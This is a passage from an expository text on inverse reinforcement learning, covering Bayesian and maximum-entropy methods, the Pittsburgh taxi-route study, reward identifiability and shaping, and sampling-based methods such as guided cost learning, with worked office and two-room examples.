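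Suppose $w$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5, and $\beta$ is 1. After a single walk along route B, the probability that $w$ is below 1 falls from 20% to 7%, and the mean rises from 2.5 to 2.95. The posterior is nearly flat above 3, because someone with $w = 3$ and someone with $w = 5$ would both take route B almost every time. The learner can see from this flat region that the data can't distinguish those rewards, which it couldn't see from the single number a margin method returns.

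In larger problems, nobody can calculate this distribution exactly, so the learner draws samples from it. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Start from a random reward and find the best policy for it.
2. Propose a small change to the reward.
3. Check whether the old policy is still the best one, and if not, repair it with a few steps of a standard planning algorithm.
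4. Move to the new reward if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay put.

After many repetitions, the sampler has visited each region of rewards roughly in proportion to that region's posterior probability. It uses only ratios of posterior probabilities, so it never has to calculate the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1.

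A learner that has to act needs a single policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the highest expected value over the posterior is the one that is optimal for the mean reward, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. The learner can therefore average its samples and solve one ordinary decision problem. In the office, it should take the detour whenever its mean estimate of $w$ is above 1. With the two candidates from before, this happens when the probability of $w = 3$ is above one third.

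The prior $P(r)$ lets a programmer add knowledge that the demonstrations don't provide. If most states probably have no reward, the programmer can use a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's algorithm finds the most probable reward under this prior when the person's policy is optimal and fully known. For adventure games, they used a prior in which similar states tend to have similar rewards, because whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure.

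They tested their method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect simulated agents. One had stopped learning before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies.

The main problem is the amount of computation. PolicyWalk may have to revise its solution to the whole decision problem at every step, and it can take a huge number of steps to produce a useful sample. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead samples action values and computes the rewards that would produce them, which is much easier than computing values from rewards. This method becomes faster than PolicyWalk as problems with discrete states get larger, and it also works when states are continuous.

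### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues went back to matching feature counts and added the missing principle for choosing between mixtures. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories whose average feature counts equal the person's, they take the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes nothing further about which trajectories the person prefers. The previous derivation of the Boltzmann formula constrained the average reward. Here there is one constraint for each feature, and each constraint brings its own multiplier $\theta_j$. The solution is

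$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} \exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau)).$$

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with every possible trajectory in the choice set. The multipliers are the reward weights, and $\beta$ is absorbed into their scale.

Finding the right multipliers is the same as finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If $\tilde f$ is the person's average feature counts, the average log-probability of a demonstration is $\theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$, and its gradient is

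$$\tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, f(\tau).$$

The first term is the person's counts and the second is the model's. The weight on rug cells goes up if the person crosses more of them than the model predicts, and down if they cross fewer. The learner stops when the two counts match. When transitions are deterministic, every local maximum of the log-probability is also a global maximum, so the search can't get stuck at a worse one. Maximum margin planning similarly compares counts, but it uses those of a single high-scoring competing trajectory instead of an average over all trajectories.

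The learner can calculate the model's counts in two passes over the states, without summing over each trajectory separately, because trajectories that reach the same state have the same possible continuations. For example, a grid of 20 by 20 cells has about 35 billion shortest paths from one corner to the opposite one, but only 400 cells.

The backward pass starts at the goal and works towards the start. It calculates

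$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. These are the ordinary equations for the best policy with one change, a "soft" maximum in place of the usual one. In the office with $w = 0$, the soft value of standing at the door is −3.87, which is also the average found earlier for someone with hidden reasons. The action probabilities follow directly from $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$.

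The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 on the starting state and spreads it through the room one time step at a time, using these action probabilities. Summing each cell's probability over all time steps gives the expected number of visits to that cell. Multiplying each cell's expected visits by its features and summing over cells gives the model's feature counts. The learner then changes the weights in the direction of the gradient and repeats both passes.

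The maximum entropy model and Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action model can give the same path different probabilities, even when both use the same reward. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch of road. In the maximum entropy model, each path has a probability of one third. In the action-by-action model, the two options at the first junction are equally probable, so the path that branches off alone gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. They consider this a defect because equally good paths should be equally probable, and because the action-by-action model can even make the best behaviour less probable than something worse.

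An uneven split of probability between the paths isn't always a defect. In an experiment by Bobu and colleagues, adding similar paths on one side of an obstacle barely changed how many people went round the other side. If the two paths that share a road are nearly the same, it may be more accurate to give each of them a probability of one quarter and the third path one half. Which model is right depends on whether people see the paths as separate options, which can't be determined from the reward.

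### The gradient in the office

Let $w$ start at 0, $\beta$ be 1, and the penalty for each step stay fixed at 1. The model gives route A a probability of 0.879, so it predicts $2 \times 0.879 = 1.76$ rug cells per walk. Since $w$ is a penalty, its gradient is the model's predicted number of rug cells minus the person's number.

Suppose every demonstration is route B, so the person's count is 0. The gradient is 1.76, and adding it to $w$ gives a new estimate of 1.76. At that value the model still predicts 0.35 rug cells, so $w$ rises to 2.11, then to 2.30 and 2.44. The estimate never stops rising, because the model gives route A some probability under any finite $w$, so a larger $w$ always fits slightly better. After a thousand updates, the estimate is about 5.1.

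A person who always goes round the rug might dislike it moderately or intensely, and their walks don't show which. So the learner needs a prior that makes extreme values of $w$ improbable. With a normal prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the most probable $w$ is about 3.0 after ten walks along B and about 4.0 after a hundred. The estimate depends heavily on the prior here.

If the person takes route A in one walk out of ten, their count becomes 0.2 rug cells per walk. The model's count matches this when the model gives route A a probability of 0.1. This happens when $w$ is 2.09, so the estimate settles there without a prior. With four walks in ten along A, it would settle at 1.19, whereas maximum margin planning gave 1.5 in both cases. This method can measure how strongly a person prefers the best route because the person occasionally departs from it. The measurement only makes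 sense if departures become rarer as they give up more reward, as the Boltzmann model assumes.

### Luck, and the economists' model

So far, we have assumed that an action always has the same result. When results are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the weight of each trajectory by the probability of its random outcomes. They describe this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour; in other cases, it can be very inaccurate.

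Suppose the office also has a side door. If it is unlocked, the walk has a reward of −2. If it is locked, the person has to come back and go round, for a reward of −14. Each happens half the time, so trying the side door has an average reward of −8, compared with a certain −6 for route B. Consider only these two options. The trajectory model gives the side door a weight of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-14} \approx 0.068,$$

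and route B a weight of $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$. It therefore predicts that the person will try the side door 96% of the time, although doing so is worse on average. It also predicts that the door will almost never be locked when they try it. The model treats luck as something the person can choose. A learner that used it on someone who sensibly avoids the side door would have to invent a strong dislike of side doors to explain their behaviour.

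In 2010, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey solved this problem by maximising causal entropy instead. Causal entropy measures only the randomness of the person's actions, each given what the person knows when they take it:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The environment's randomness no longer counts, and the model has to take the transition probabilities as they are. In the backward pass, the value of an action becomes its reward plus the plain average of what follows:

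$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

The soft maximum now applies only to actions, because the person doesn't choose the outcomes. The side door now has a value of −8 and a probability of $1/(1 + e^2)$, or about 12%. The learner still adjusts the weights by the person's feature counts minus the model's. The two versions are identical when every action has only one possible outcome.

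The equations of the causal version are also those of the economists' dynamic discrete choice model. In that model, the person knows the private shocks $\varepsilon(a)$ to the current options but not the ones that later decisions will bring. The value of reaching a state is therefore the average, over possible shocks, of the best option there. For independent extreme-value shocks with mean zero and scale $\sigma$, this average has an exact formula:

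$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \big(Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)\big)\big] = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, this is the soft maximum. The economists' model also treats the next state as random and takes a plain average over it. The equations for $V$ and $Q$ are then the same in both models, which is why the models predict the same behaviour, as Kang proved. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm computes these same soft values when it solves the decision problem under each guess.

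The connection is useful because each field has tools the other lacks. Rawat and Rust note that economists developed conditional choice probability estimators, which start from how often people take each action. In the office, if the person takes A once for every nine times they take B, the Boltzmann odds require $\exp(2 - 2w) = 1/9$, so $w$ is 2.10. The learner calculates this directly, without repeated passes. (The maximum entropy estimate is slightly lower, at 2.09, because that model assigns a 1.6% probability to route C, which nobody took.) In problems with many decisions in a row, this method saves the learner from solving the whole problem for every guess at the reward. However, it needs enough data to estimate the frequencies, and $w$ is still infinite if the person never takes route A.

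Machine-learning researchers have focused on scaling up the calculation, for example by replacing the weighted sum of features with a neural network.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed their method to learn how drivers choose routes. They believed their 2008 study was the largest application of inverse reinforcement learning up to then. They collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Software matched the records to a map and split them into about 13,000 trips. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops, then used a fifth of the rest for training and kept 7,403 for testing.

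The model represented the road network around Pittsburgh as a decision process with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each way of continuing at an intersection. The 22 features counted a route's miles by road type, speed category and number of lanes, and its turns by type. The learner used one set of weights for all drivers, although each trip had its own destination. To save computing time, it compared each trip with only a limited set of reasonably good routes.

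Each model then had to predict the routes of the test trips from their start and end points:

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log-probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-by-action model | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Cheapest route under the action-by-action model's weights | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
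| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model was significantly better than the others on every measure, but most of its accuracy didn't depend on learning preferences, since predicting the fastest route got 72% of the distance right. It beat the action-by-action model by only 1.5 percentage points of distance. The gap in log-probability is more impressive, because the maximum entropy model gave the real route nearly three times as much probability on a typical trip.

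The learner can also use these probabilities to guess where a driver is going. For each possible destination, it uses Bayes' rule to compare how good the remaining trip would be with how good the whole trip would have been from the start. A driver heading west has made a poor start on a trip to the east, so the eastern destinations become less probable. A model that only predicts a best route can't make this calculation.

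These results don't prove that the learned weights are the drivers' real preferences. The test trips came from the same drivers on the same roads, so the weights could predict them well by capturing habits that would change if the roads did. The study measured prediction, which is mostly what a navigation system needs. The largest published application is now also a navigation system. According to Rawat and Rust, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16–24%.

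## How much of the reward can behaviour reveal?

Even many more GPS records might not have revealed what the drivers in the taxi study preferred. Suppose a learner could watch someone for ever and knew exactly how that person chooses. A reward function is identifiable if this learner could single it out from all the others. The problem is harder if the person's decision rule is also unknown. In the office, $w$ is identifiable for a Boltzmann-rational person because it is the only unknown number in the learner's formula for the reward. Without the formula, the learner has to consider every possible reward for every action in every state, and many combinations of these rewards lead to identical behaviour.

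### Rewards that fit anything

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities whatever a perfect chooser does, and so does a reward of 1 for the action the chooser takes in each state and 0 for every other action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) conclude in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a perfect chooser's behaviour reveals very little about the reward.

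A noisy chooser gives away more, but not enough. Take the maximum causal entropy model with $\beta = 1$, and suppose the learner has worked out the person's exact policy $\pi$. Then the reward

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

fits, whatever $\pi$ is, as long as every action has some probability. To check this, suppose that the value of every state is 0. The value of an action is then just its reward, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, and the soft maximum over actions is $\log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \log 1 = 0$, which agrees with the starting assumption. The model's action probabilities are $\exp(Q - V) = \pi(a \mid s)$, exactly as observed. Under this reward, no state is better than any other, so someone who plans twenty steps ahead looks the same as someone who simply likes each action for its own sake.

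Cao and colleagues prove that there is one such reward for every possible value function. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state, and the only reward that produces both the policy $\pi$ and the values $v$ is

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves one number per state undetermined. The observer can see how the actions in a state compare with one another, but not how good it is to be in that state.

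### Potential-based shaping

The terms added to $\log \pi$ in that formula were first studied for reward shaping, the common practice of adding extra rewards to guide a machine while it learns. Shaping can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

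Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. If the potential is higher near the goal, riding towards the goal earns something and riding away costs something. Without discounting, a full circle earns exactly nothing.

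The proof is short. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels with the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After $n$ steps, only $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ is left. The first term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, because $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. So the shaping changes the return of every trajectory that starts in $s_0$ by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$.

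All the totals change by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. A noisy chooser's behaviour doesn't change either. Skalse and colleagues show that the soft action values in state $s$ all fall by $\Phi(s)$, which cancels out of the choice probabilities. An observer therefore can't distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it, however much behaviour they see in that environment.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward may alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. In a single known environment, other changes can also leave behaviour the same. If someone always takes route B, for example, making route C slightly worse doesn't change their choice.

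### The blocked door

Suppose two rooms are joined by a door. At each step, the person can stay where they are or try the door, which takes them to the other room. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and give room 1 a potential of 0 and room 2 a potential of 10. The shaping rewards are

| | Stay | Try the door |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 0 | +9 |
| Room 2 | −1 | −10 |

Moving from room 1 to room 2 gains $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, and each step spent in room 2 afterwards costs $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$. The total from room 1 is

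$$9 - (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots) = 9 - 9 = 0,$$

which is also the total for staying in room 1. If the person truly doesn't care about rooms or doors, so that their reward is 0 everywhere, a learner could still settle on the numbers in this table. They fit the person's behaviour perfectly.

Now somebody bolts the door, so that pushing it leaves the machine in room 1. The learned reward still gives 9 for each push, but the machine never incurs the later penalties for being in room 2. Pushing for ever is worth $9/(1 - 0.9) = 90$ and staying put is worth 0, so the machine keeps pushing.

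The same thing can happen if the person dislikes using the door. Suppose their true reward for trying it from room 1 is −5. With the same potentials, the learned reward is +4. This does no harm while the door works, because going through and staying on the other side is worth $4 - 9 = -5$ in total, so the machine avoids the door as the person does. Once the door is bolted, the machine gets a reward of 4 each time it pushes the door.

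This weakens the case for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour. In the office, the learner adapted well when somebody removed the rug, but only because its formula could not include shaping.

If the learner attached the reward to where the person ended up instead of to the attempt, a push that left them in room 1 would earn $0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$. But this creates a new ambiguity. While the door worked, nobody ever pushed it and stayed in room 1, so the data don't constrain the reward for that outcome. More generally, a learner can move reward from one possible outcome of an action to another, as long as the average stays the same.

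Skalse and colleagues consider two environments in which some actions have different transition probabilities. They prove that, for any numbers assigned to those actions, some reward function fits the behaviour in the first environment perfectly and has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards in the second. The theorem requires that the reward can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, a noisy chooser's behaviour determines it up to shaping, but shaping alone was enough to cause the problem in the door example.

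### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues apply the same analysis to many other kinds of data. For each kind, they ask which changes to the reward would leave even an unlimited supply of data unchanged. They call these changes the invariances of the data.

| What the learner observes | What it can't determine |
|---|---|
| All the actions that a perfect chooser considers best | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
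| A Boltzmann-rational person's policy | Shaping, and how reward is divided between an action's outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the reward of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of trajectories | The reward of impossible steps |
| Noise-free comparisons of pieces of trajectories | The same, and the scale of the reward, sometimes more |

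Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. Perfect answers show only which option has the higher reward, while the rate of mistakes also shows how large the difference is. This advantage holds only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly.

Comparing pieces of trajectories rules out shaping because a piece can be a single step. The person can then say whether trying the door once is better than staying put once. However, they would have to ignore what the step leads to, and probably few people could judge a step towards room 2 without thinking about room 2.

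Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues consider data good enough for a purpose if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result for that purpose. Most of the sources they study, including demonstrations from perfect and noisy choosers, are good enough for finding the best policy in the same environment. Noise-free comparisons can fail when outcomes are random, because weighing a gamble requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Hardly any source is good enough for finding the best policy in a new environment.

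### Ways to make the reward unique

To find the reward itself, the learner needs an extra assumption or extra data. Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state, called an anchor action. For example, they might give the option of buying nothing a reward of 0. If the anchor is action $a_0$ with reward $g(s)$, the formula from Cao and colleagues becomes

$$V(s) = g(s) - \log \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_0)\, V(s').$$

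The learner knows everything in this equation except $V$, and the equation has only one solution. The learner then substitutes $V$ back into the formula to get the reward of every other action.

Suppose the person stays put 80% of the time in room 1 and 90% of the time in room 2, and the learner assumes that staying has a reward of 0 in both rooms. The values are $-\log(0.8)/0.1 = 2.23$ for room 1 and $-\log(0.9)/0.1 = 1.05$ for room 2. Trying the door from room 1 therefore has a reward of

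$$\log 0.2 + 2.23 - 0.9 \times 1.05 \approx -0.33,$$

and trying it from room 2 has a reward of −3.26.

But suppose the person actually finds room 2 slightly unpleasant, so staying there has a reward of −1. The same calculation then gives +8.67 for trying the door from room 1. An error of 1 in the anchor causes an error of 9 in the answer, because the person would receive that −1 at every future step. The observed behaviour fits both answers equally well, so the learner cannot detect the mistake.

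van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that an average works as well as a single action. It is enough to know, for each state, the average reward under some fixed way of acting. A researcher could measure this average if a second dataset recorded rewards directly, which seems safer than assuming it.

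**Rewards that depend only on the state.** If every action in a room has the same immediate reward, any preference between actions must come from where they lead:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,b)\big]\, V(s').$$

Behaviour can sometimes show that this assumption is false. The person above mostly stays in whichever room they are in. If the reward depended only on the room, staying in room 1 would mean that room 1 is better, and staying in room 2 would mean the opposite, so no such reward can explain both. The obvious explanation is that using the door is a nuisance, which would mean that the reward also depends on the action.

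Even when the assumption holds, whether the reward can be identified depends on the layout. Cao and colleagues show that, with deterministic transitions, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when a chain of links connects all the states, where two states are linked if the person can reach both in one step from the same place. For example, someone walking on a chessboard who must move to a neighbouring square at every step can reach only white squares from a black one and only black squares from a white one, so no chain connects the two colours. Adding $c$ to the reward of every black square and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every white one does not change their behaviour. If they may also stand still, they can reach both colours in one step, which links the colours and removes the ambiguity. Some adversarial methods, which train neural networks to recover rewards, rely on this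 kind of restriction to separate the reward from shaping.

Suppose the learner also watches the person in a second environment, where the door is bolted. Trying the door and staying put now lead to the same place, so the odds between them depend only on their immediate rewards. If trying the door had a reward of 9 and staying had a reward of 0, the person would try the door about 8,100 times as often as they stayed. A person who doesn't care either way would do each half the time, so the learner would reject the shaped reward almost immediately.

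Cao and colleagues prove that a person's behaviour in two environments determines their reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough and the reward is the same in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that two environments can fail to do this because one shaping in the first and another in the second may produce the same altered reward. For example, if the only change is that a door now leads to room 3 instead of room 2, behaviour still cannot reveal a potential that is equal in those two rooms and different elsewhere.

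The required difference can be large. If the discount factor stays the same, each action whose transition probabilities change gives one equation about the potentials, and with $n$ states the learner needs at least $n - 1$ of them. For two rooms, bolting one door from one side is enough, but in an office of 400 cells, at least 399 moves would have to lead somewhere new.

An experimenter who can redesign the environment can learn much more about the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a learner free to choose any environment can find a reward on $d$ states to within $\epsilon$ using on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ environments. The paper separates ambiguities that a new environment could resolve from those that no environment could, such as the scale of the reward when the person always chooses optimally, and treats the second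 kind as superficial. Outside a laboratory or simulator, though, few observers can change a person's environment so freely.

**Different planning horizons.** The learner can also compare people who look ahead by different amounts. For a second person with a discount factor of 0.5, the shaped reward would make going to room 2 and staying there worth $9 - (0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 8$, compared with 0 for staying in room 1. They would strongly prefer to go through the door. If they show no such preference, the shaped reward is wrong. The result from Cao and colleagues also covers this case, but it requires the two people to have identical rewards and the learner to know both discount factors. Van der Laan and colleagues note that choices don't reveal a discount factor without further assumptions or information.

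**Deadlines.** If a task ends after a fixed number of steps, a single person's horizon shortens as the deadline approaches. On the last step the person has nothing left to plan for, so if the learner knows what each final state is worth, the person's choices reveal how the immediate rewards of the actions in each state differ. They don't reveal how rewards compare between states, so one number per state is still missing. The learner can infer these numbers from earlier choices, which depend on the states the person expects to pass through before the deadline. In the proof about shaping, the leftover term $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n)$ no longer vanishes, and it depends on where the person ends up.

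Kim, Garg and colleagues showed in 2021 when this is enough in deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended their result to random ones. It depends on the graph of possible moves. If the person can stand still at the start and reach every state within $d$ steps, a deadline of $d + 1$ steps or more is enough. A longer deadline also works if two loops through the starting state have lengths with no common factor above 1. The chessboard still fails because every loop has an even length. After a given number of steps, the walker is always on the same colour, so a potential that depends only on colour adds the same leftover term to every route. The method also assumes that the reward stays the same and that the learner sees enough attempts to estimate the person's policy separately at each step before the deadline.

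### Keeping all the rewards that fit

A learner can report every reward that fits the behaviour, called the feasible reward set, instead of making more assumptions. For a person who always chooses perfectly, this set consists of all the solutions to Ng and Russell's inequalities. In the office example, if a person always takes route B, the feasible set is $w \geq 1$. The set makes the uncertainty explicit, but it includes rewards under which everything is equally good, unless a formula or restriction excludes them.

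In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) show how to narrow the set of feasible rewards using several imperfect demonstrators. The learner is given a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible return. It finds the feasible set for each demonstrator and keeps only the rewards that appear in every set, so adding a demonstrator can never make the final set larger.

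Suppose a second person with the same $w$ takes route A, and the learner knows that this choice is at most 1 worse than the best. Route A falls short of route B by $2w - 2$, so $w$ can be at most 1.5. The first person's choice showed that $w$ is at least 1, so $w$ lies between 1 and 1.5. Watching the first person, who chose perfectly, take route B again and again would never have given the upper limit.

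The approach doesn't need a formula for how people make mistakes, which is an advantage. But somebody has to set a limit on how far each person can fall short, and that shortfall is measured by a reward nobody knows yet. If the limit is too tight, the learner will rule out the true reward.

### Predictions that don't need the true reward

A learner with a set of rewards can still make a firm prediction if every reward in the set leads to the same prediction. The person who stays put 80% of the time in room 1 and 90% in room 2 is a simple test case. For three rewards that fit this behaviour exactly, the table compares trying the door at every step with always staying put, starting from room 1. A positive number means that trying the door is better.

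| Reward | Door works | Door bolted |
|---|---|---|
| $\log \pi$ | −17.1 | −13.9 |
| Staying has a reward of 0 in both rooms | −17.1 | −3.3 |
| Staying has a reward of −1 in room 2 | −17.1 | +86.7 |

While the door works, all three agree. Once it is bolted, they don't even agree about which policy is better.

The agreement in the first column holds generally. van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference in value between any two policies is the same for every reward that fits the person's behaviour, provided the transition probabilities and discount factor match those under which the person was observed. Shaping moves the value of every policy by the same amount, so it cancels in the difference. A researcher can therefore compare policies using $\log \pi$ in place of the unknown reward.

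This covers some changes that sound like new environments. If a clinic stops offering a treatment, or a website withdraws an option, the remaining actions still work as before. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the learner can predict how the person would then choose and how much value they would lose. Removing an action is different from leaving it available and changing what it does. In the two rooms, the learner can predict what happens if a rule forbids using the door, but not what happens if the door is bolted and people can still push it.

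A known tax on an action is also safe, because subtracting the same amount from every reward function that fits the behaviour leaves those functions differing only by shaping. This helps explain why economists can sometimes predict a policy's effects without fully identifying preferences. For the Danish car tax that Rawat and Rust describe, the learner would also need to know how much reward a person loses with each krone. If the tax changed the transition probabilities, for example by altering how used-car prices move over time, the guarantee would no longer apply, and the prediction would depend on which anchor the economist chose.

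With a finite amount of data, the learner has to estimate $\pi$ and the transition probabilities, so even an identifiable quantity comes with error. Older economic methods gave confidence intervals but required a simple formula for the reward. Flexible machine-learning methods dropped the formula and generally lost the intervals. van der Laan and colleagues combine the two in several steps:

1. Train a model to predict the person's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities as the reward.
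2. Estimate the transition probabilities, and use both estimates to calculate the quantity of interest, such as the gain from switching policies.
3. Work out how much small errors in each estimate would change that quantity.
4. Use this sensitivity and a separate set of trajectories to correct the first answer.

The correction removes the main effect of the errors. The remaining error depends on their products and squares, which shrink quickly if both estimates are reasonably good. The final estimate is then approximately normally distributed, with a standard error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ trajectories, which gives the interval.

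These intervals require every action to have a probability safely above zero in every state. If the person never tries the door, $\log \pi$ is minus infinity, much as $w$ had no finite estimate for someone who never took route A. The intervals also cover only the uncertainty that comes from limited data. If the person doesn't choose according to the assumed model, or the learner has the wrong discount factor, a narrow interval can be centred on the wrong number.

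## How do the methods work when the problem is large and its dynamics unknown?

Most of the classical methods must solve a planning problem for every reward they try. In the office, this only means comparing three totals. For a robot arm with seven joints, a state must include at least the angle and speed of each joint, which makes 14 numbers. If each could take ten values, there would be $10^{14}$ states. Rawat and Rust note that the operations needed for one round of the standard planning calculation are proportional to the square of the number of states, and the learner needs many rounds for each trial reward.

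The calculation also needs the transition probabilities. A street map supplies them for a taxi driver, but nobody can write them down for almonds tumbling out of a cup. However, a learner can often try an action on a real robot or in a simulator and see what happens.

### Sampling trajectories instead of summing over them

The maximum entropy model needs $Z$, the sum of $\exp(r(\tau))$ over every possible trajectory. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate it from $M$ trajectories that the learner samples from some distribution $q$:

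$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(r_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for some trajectories being sampled more often than others, a technique called importance sampling. The learner then looks for the reward that maximises the average of $r_\theta(\tau)$ over the demonstrations minus the logarithm of this estimate. Because $r_\theta$ is a neural network, nobody has to choose the features by hand.

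The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on $q$. In the office with $w = 0$, the true $Z$ is 0.0208. If the learner samples the three routes equally often, its estimate is 0.055 when it draws route A, 0.0074 when it draws B and 0.00014 when it draws C. These estimates average to the true $Z$, but a single one can be wrong by a factor of 150. If the learner instead draws each route with its Boltzmann probability, one sample is enough, because every route gives the true $Z$. Route A, for example, gives $e^{-4}/0.879 = 0.0208$.

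So the best $q$ is the behaviour of a noisy chooser with the current reward. But finding that behaviour is the planning problem that the learner was trying to avoid. Finn and colleagues therefore improve $q$ and the reward together:

1. Run the current controller on the robot a few times and record the trajectories.
2. Change the reward so that the demonstrations score higher and the recorded trajectories score lower, weighting each recorded trajectory by $\exp(r)/q$.
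3. Fit a simple local model of the dynamics to the latest recordings, use it to improve the controller slightly under the new reward, and repeat.

The learner takes one small planning step each time it changes the reward, whereas the classical methods solve the whole planning problem each time. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities in advance because it learns what each action does from the robot's own motion.

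Finn and colleagues tested this on a real robot that had to put a plate in a dish rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. When they wrote a reward for the plate task by hand, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. People then gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by guiding the robot's arm. The resulting controllers placed the plate every time and succeeded at pouring 84.7% of the time. An earlier sampling method that doesn't adapt $q$ never placed the plate and succeeded at pouring 10% of the time.

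But when Finn and colleagues kept only the learned reward and used it to train a new controller, the success rate stayed at 100% for plates and fell to 34% for pouring. Guided cost learning recovers both a reward and a policy, but the reward may be reliable only near the trajectories that the robot tried. They point out that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. That is enough if the robot only needs to pour almonds, but it gives up the main advantage of inferring a reward.

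### Matching behaviour with a discriminator

If only the policy matters, the learner may not need to infer a reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) works out which policy results from inferring a reward and then planning with it, and presents a way to learn that policy directly.

Their argument uses the occupancy measure of a policy, which is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state:

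$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

If a person takes route B nine times in ten and route A otherwise, the first step towards B has an occupancy of 0.9 and the first step towards A has 0.1. Occupancy measures are feature counts with a separate feature for every state and action. The average return of any policy is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, and no two policies have the same occupancy measure.

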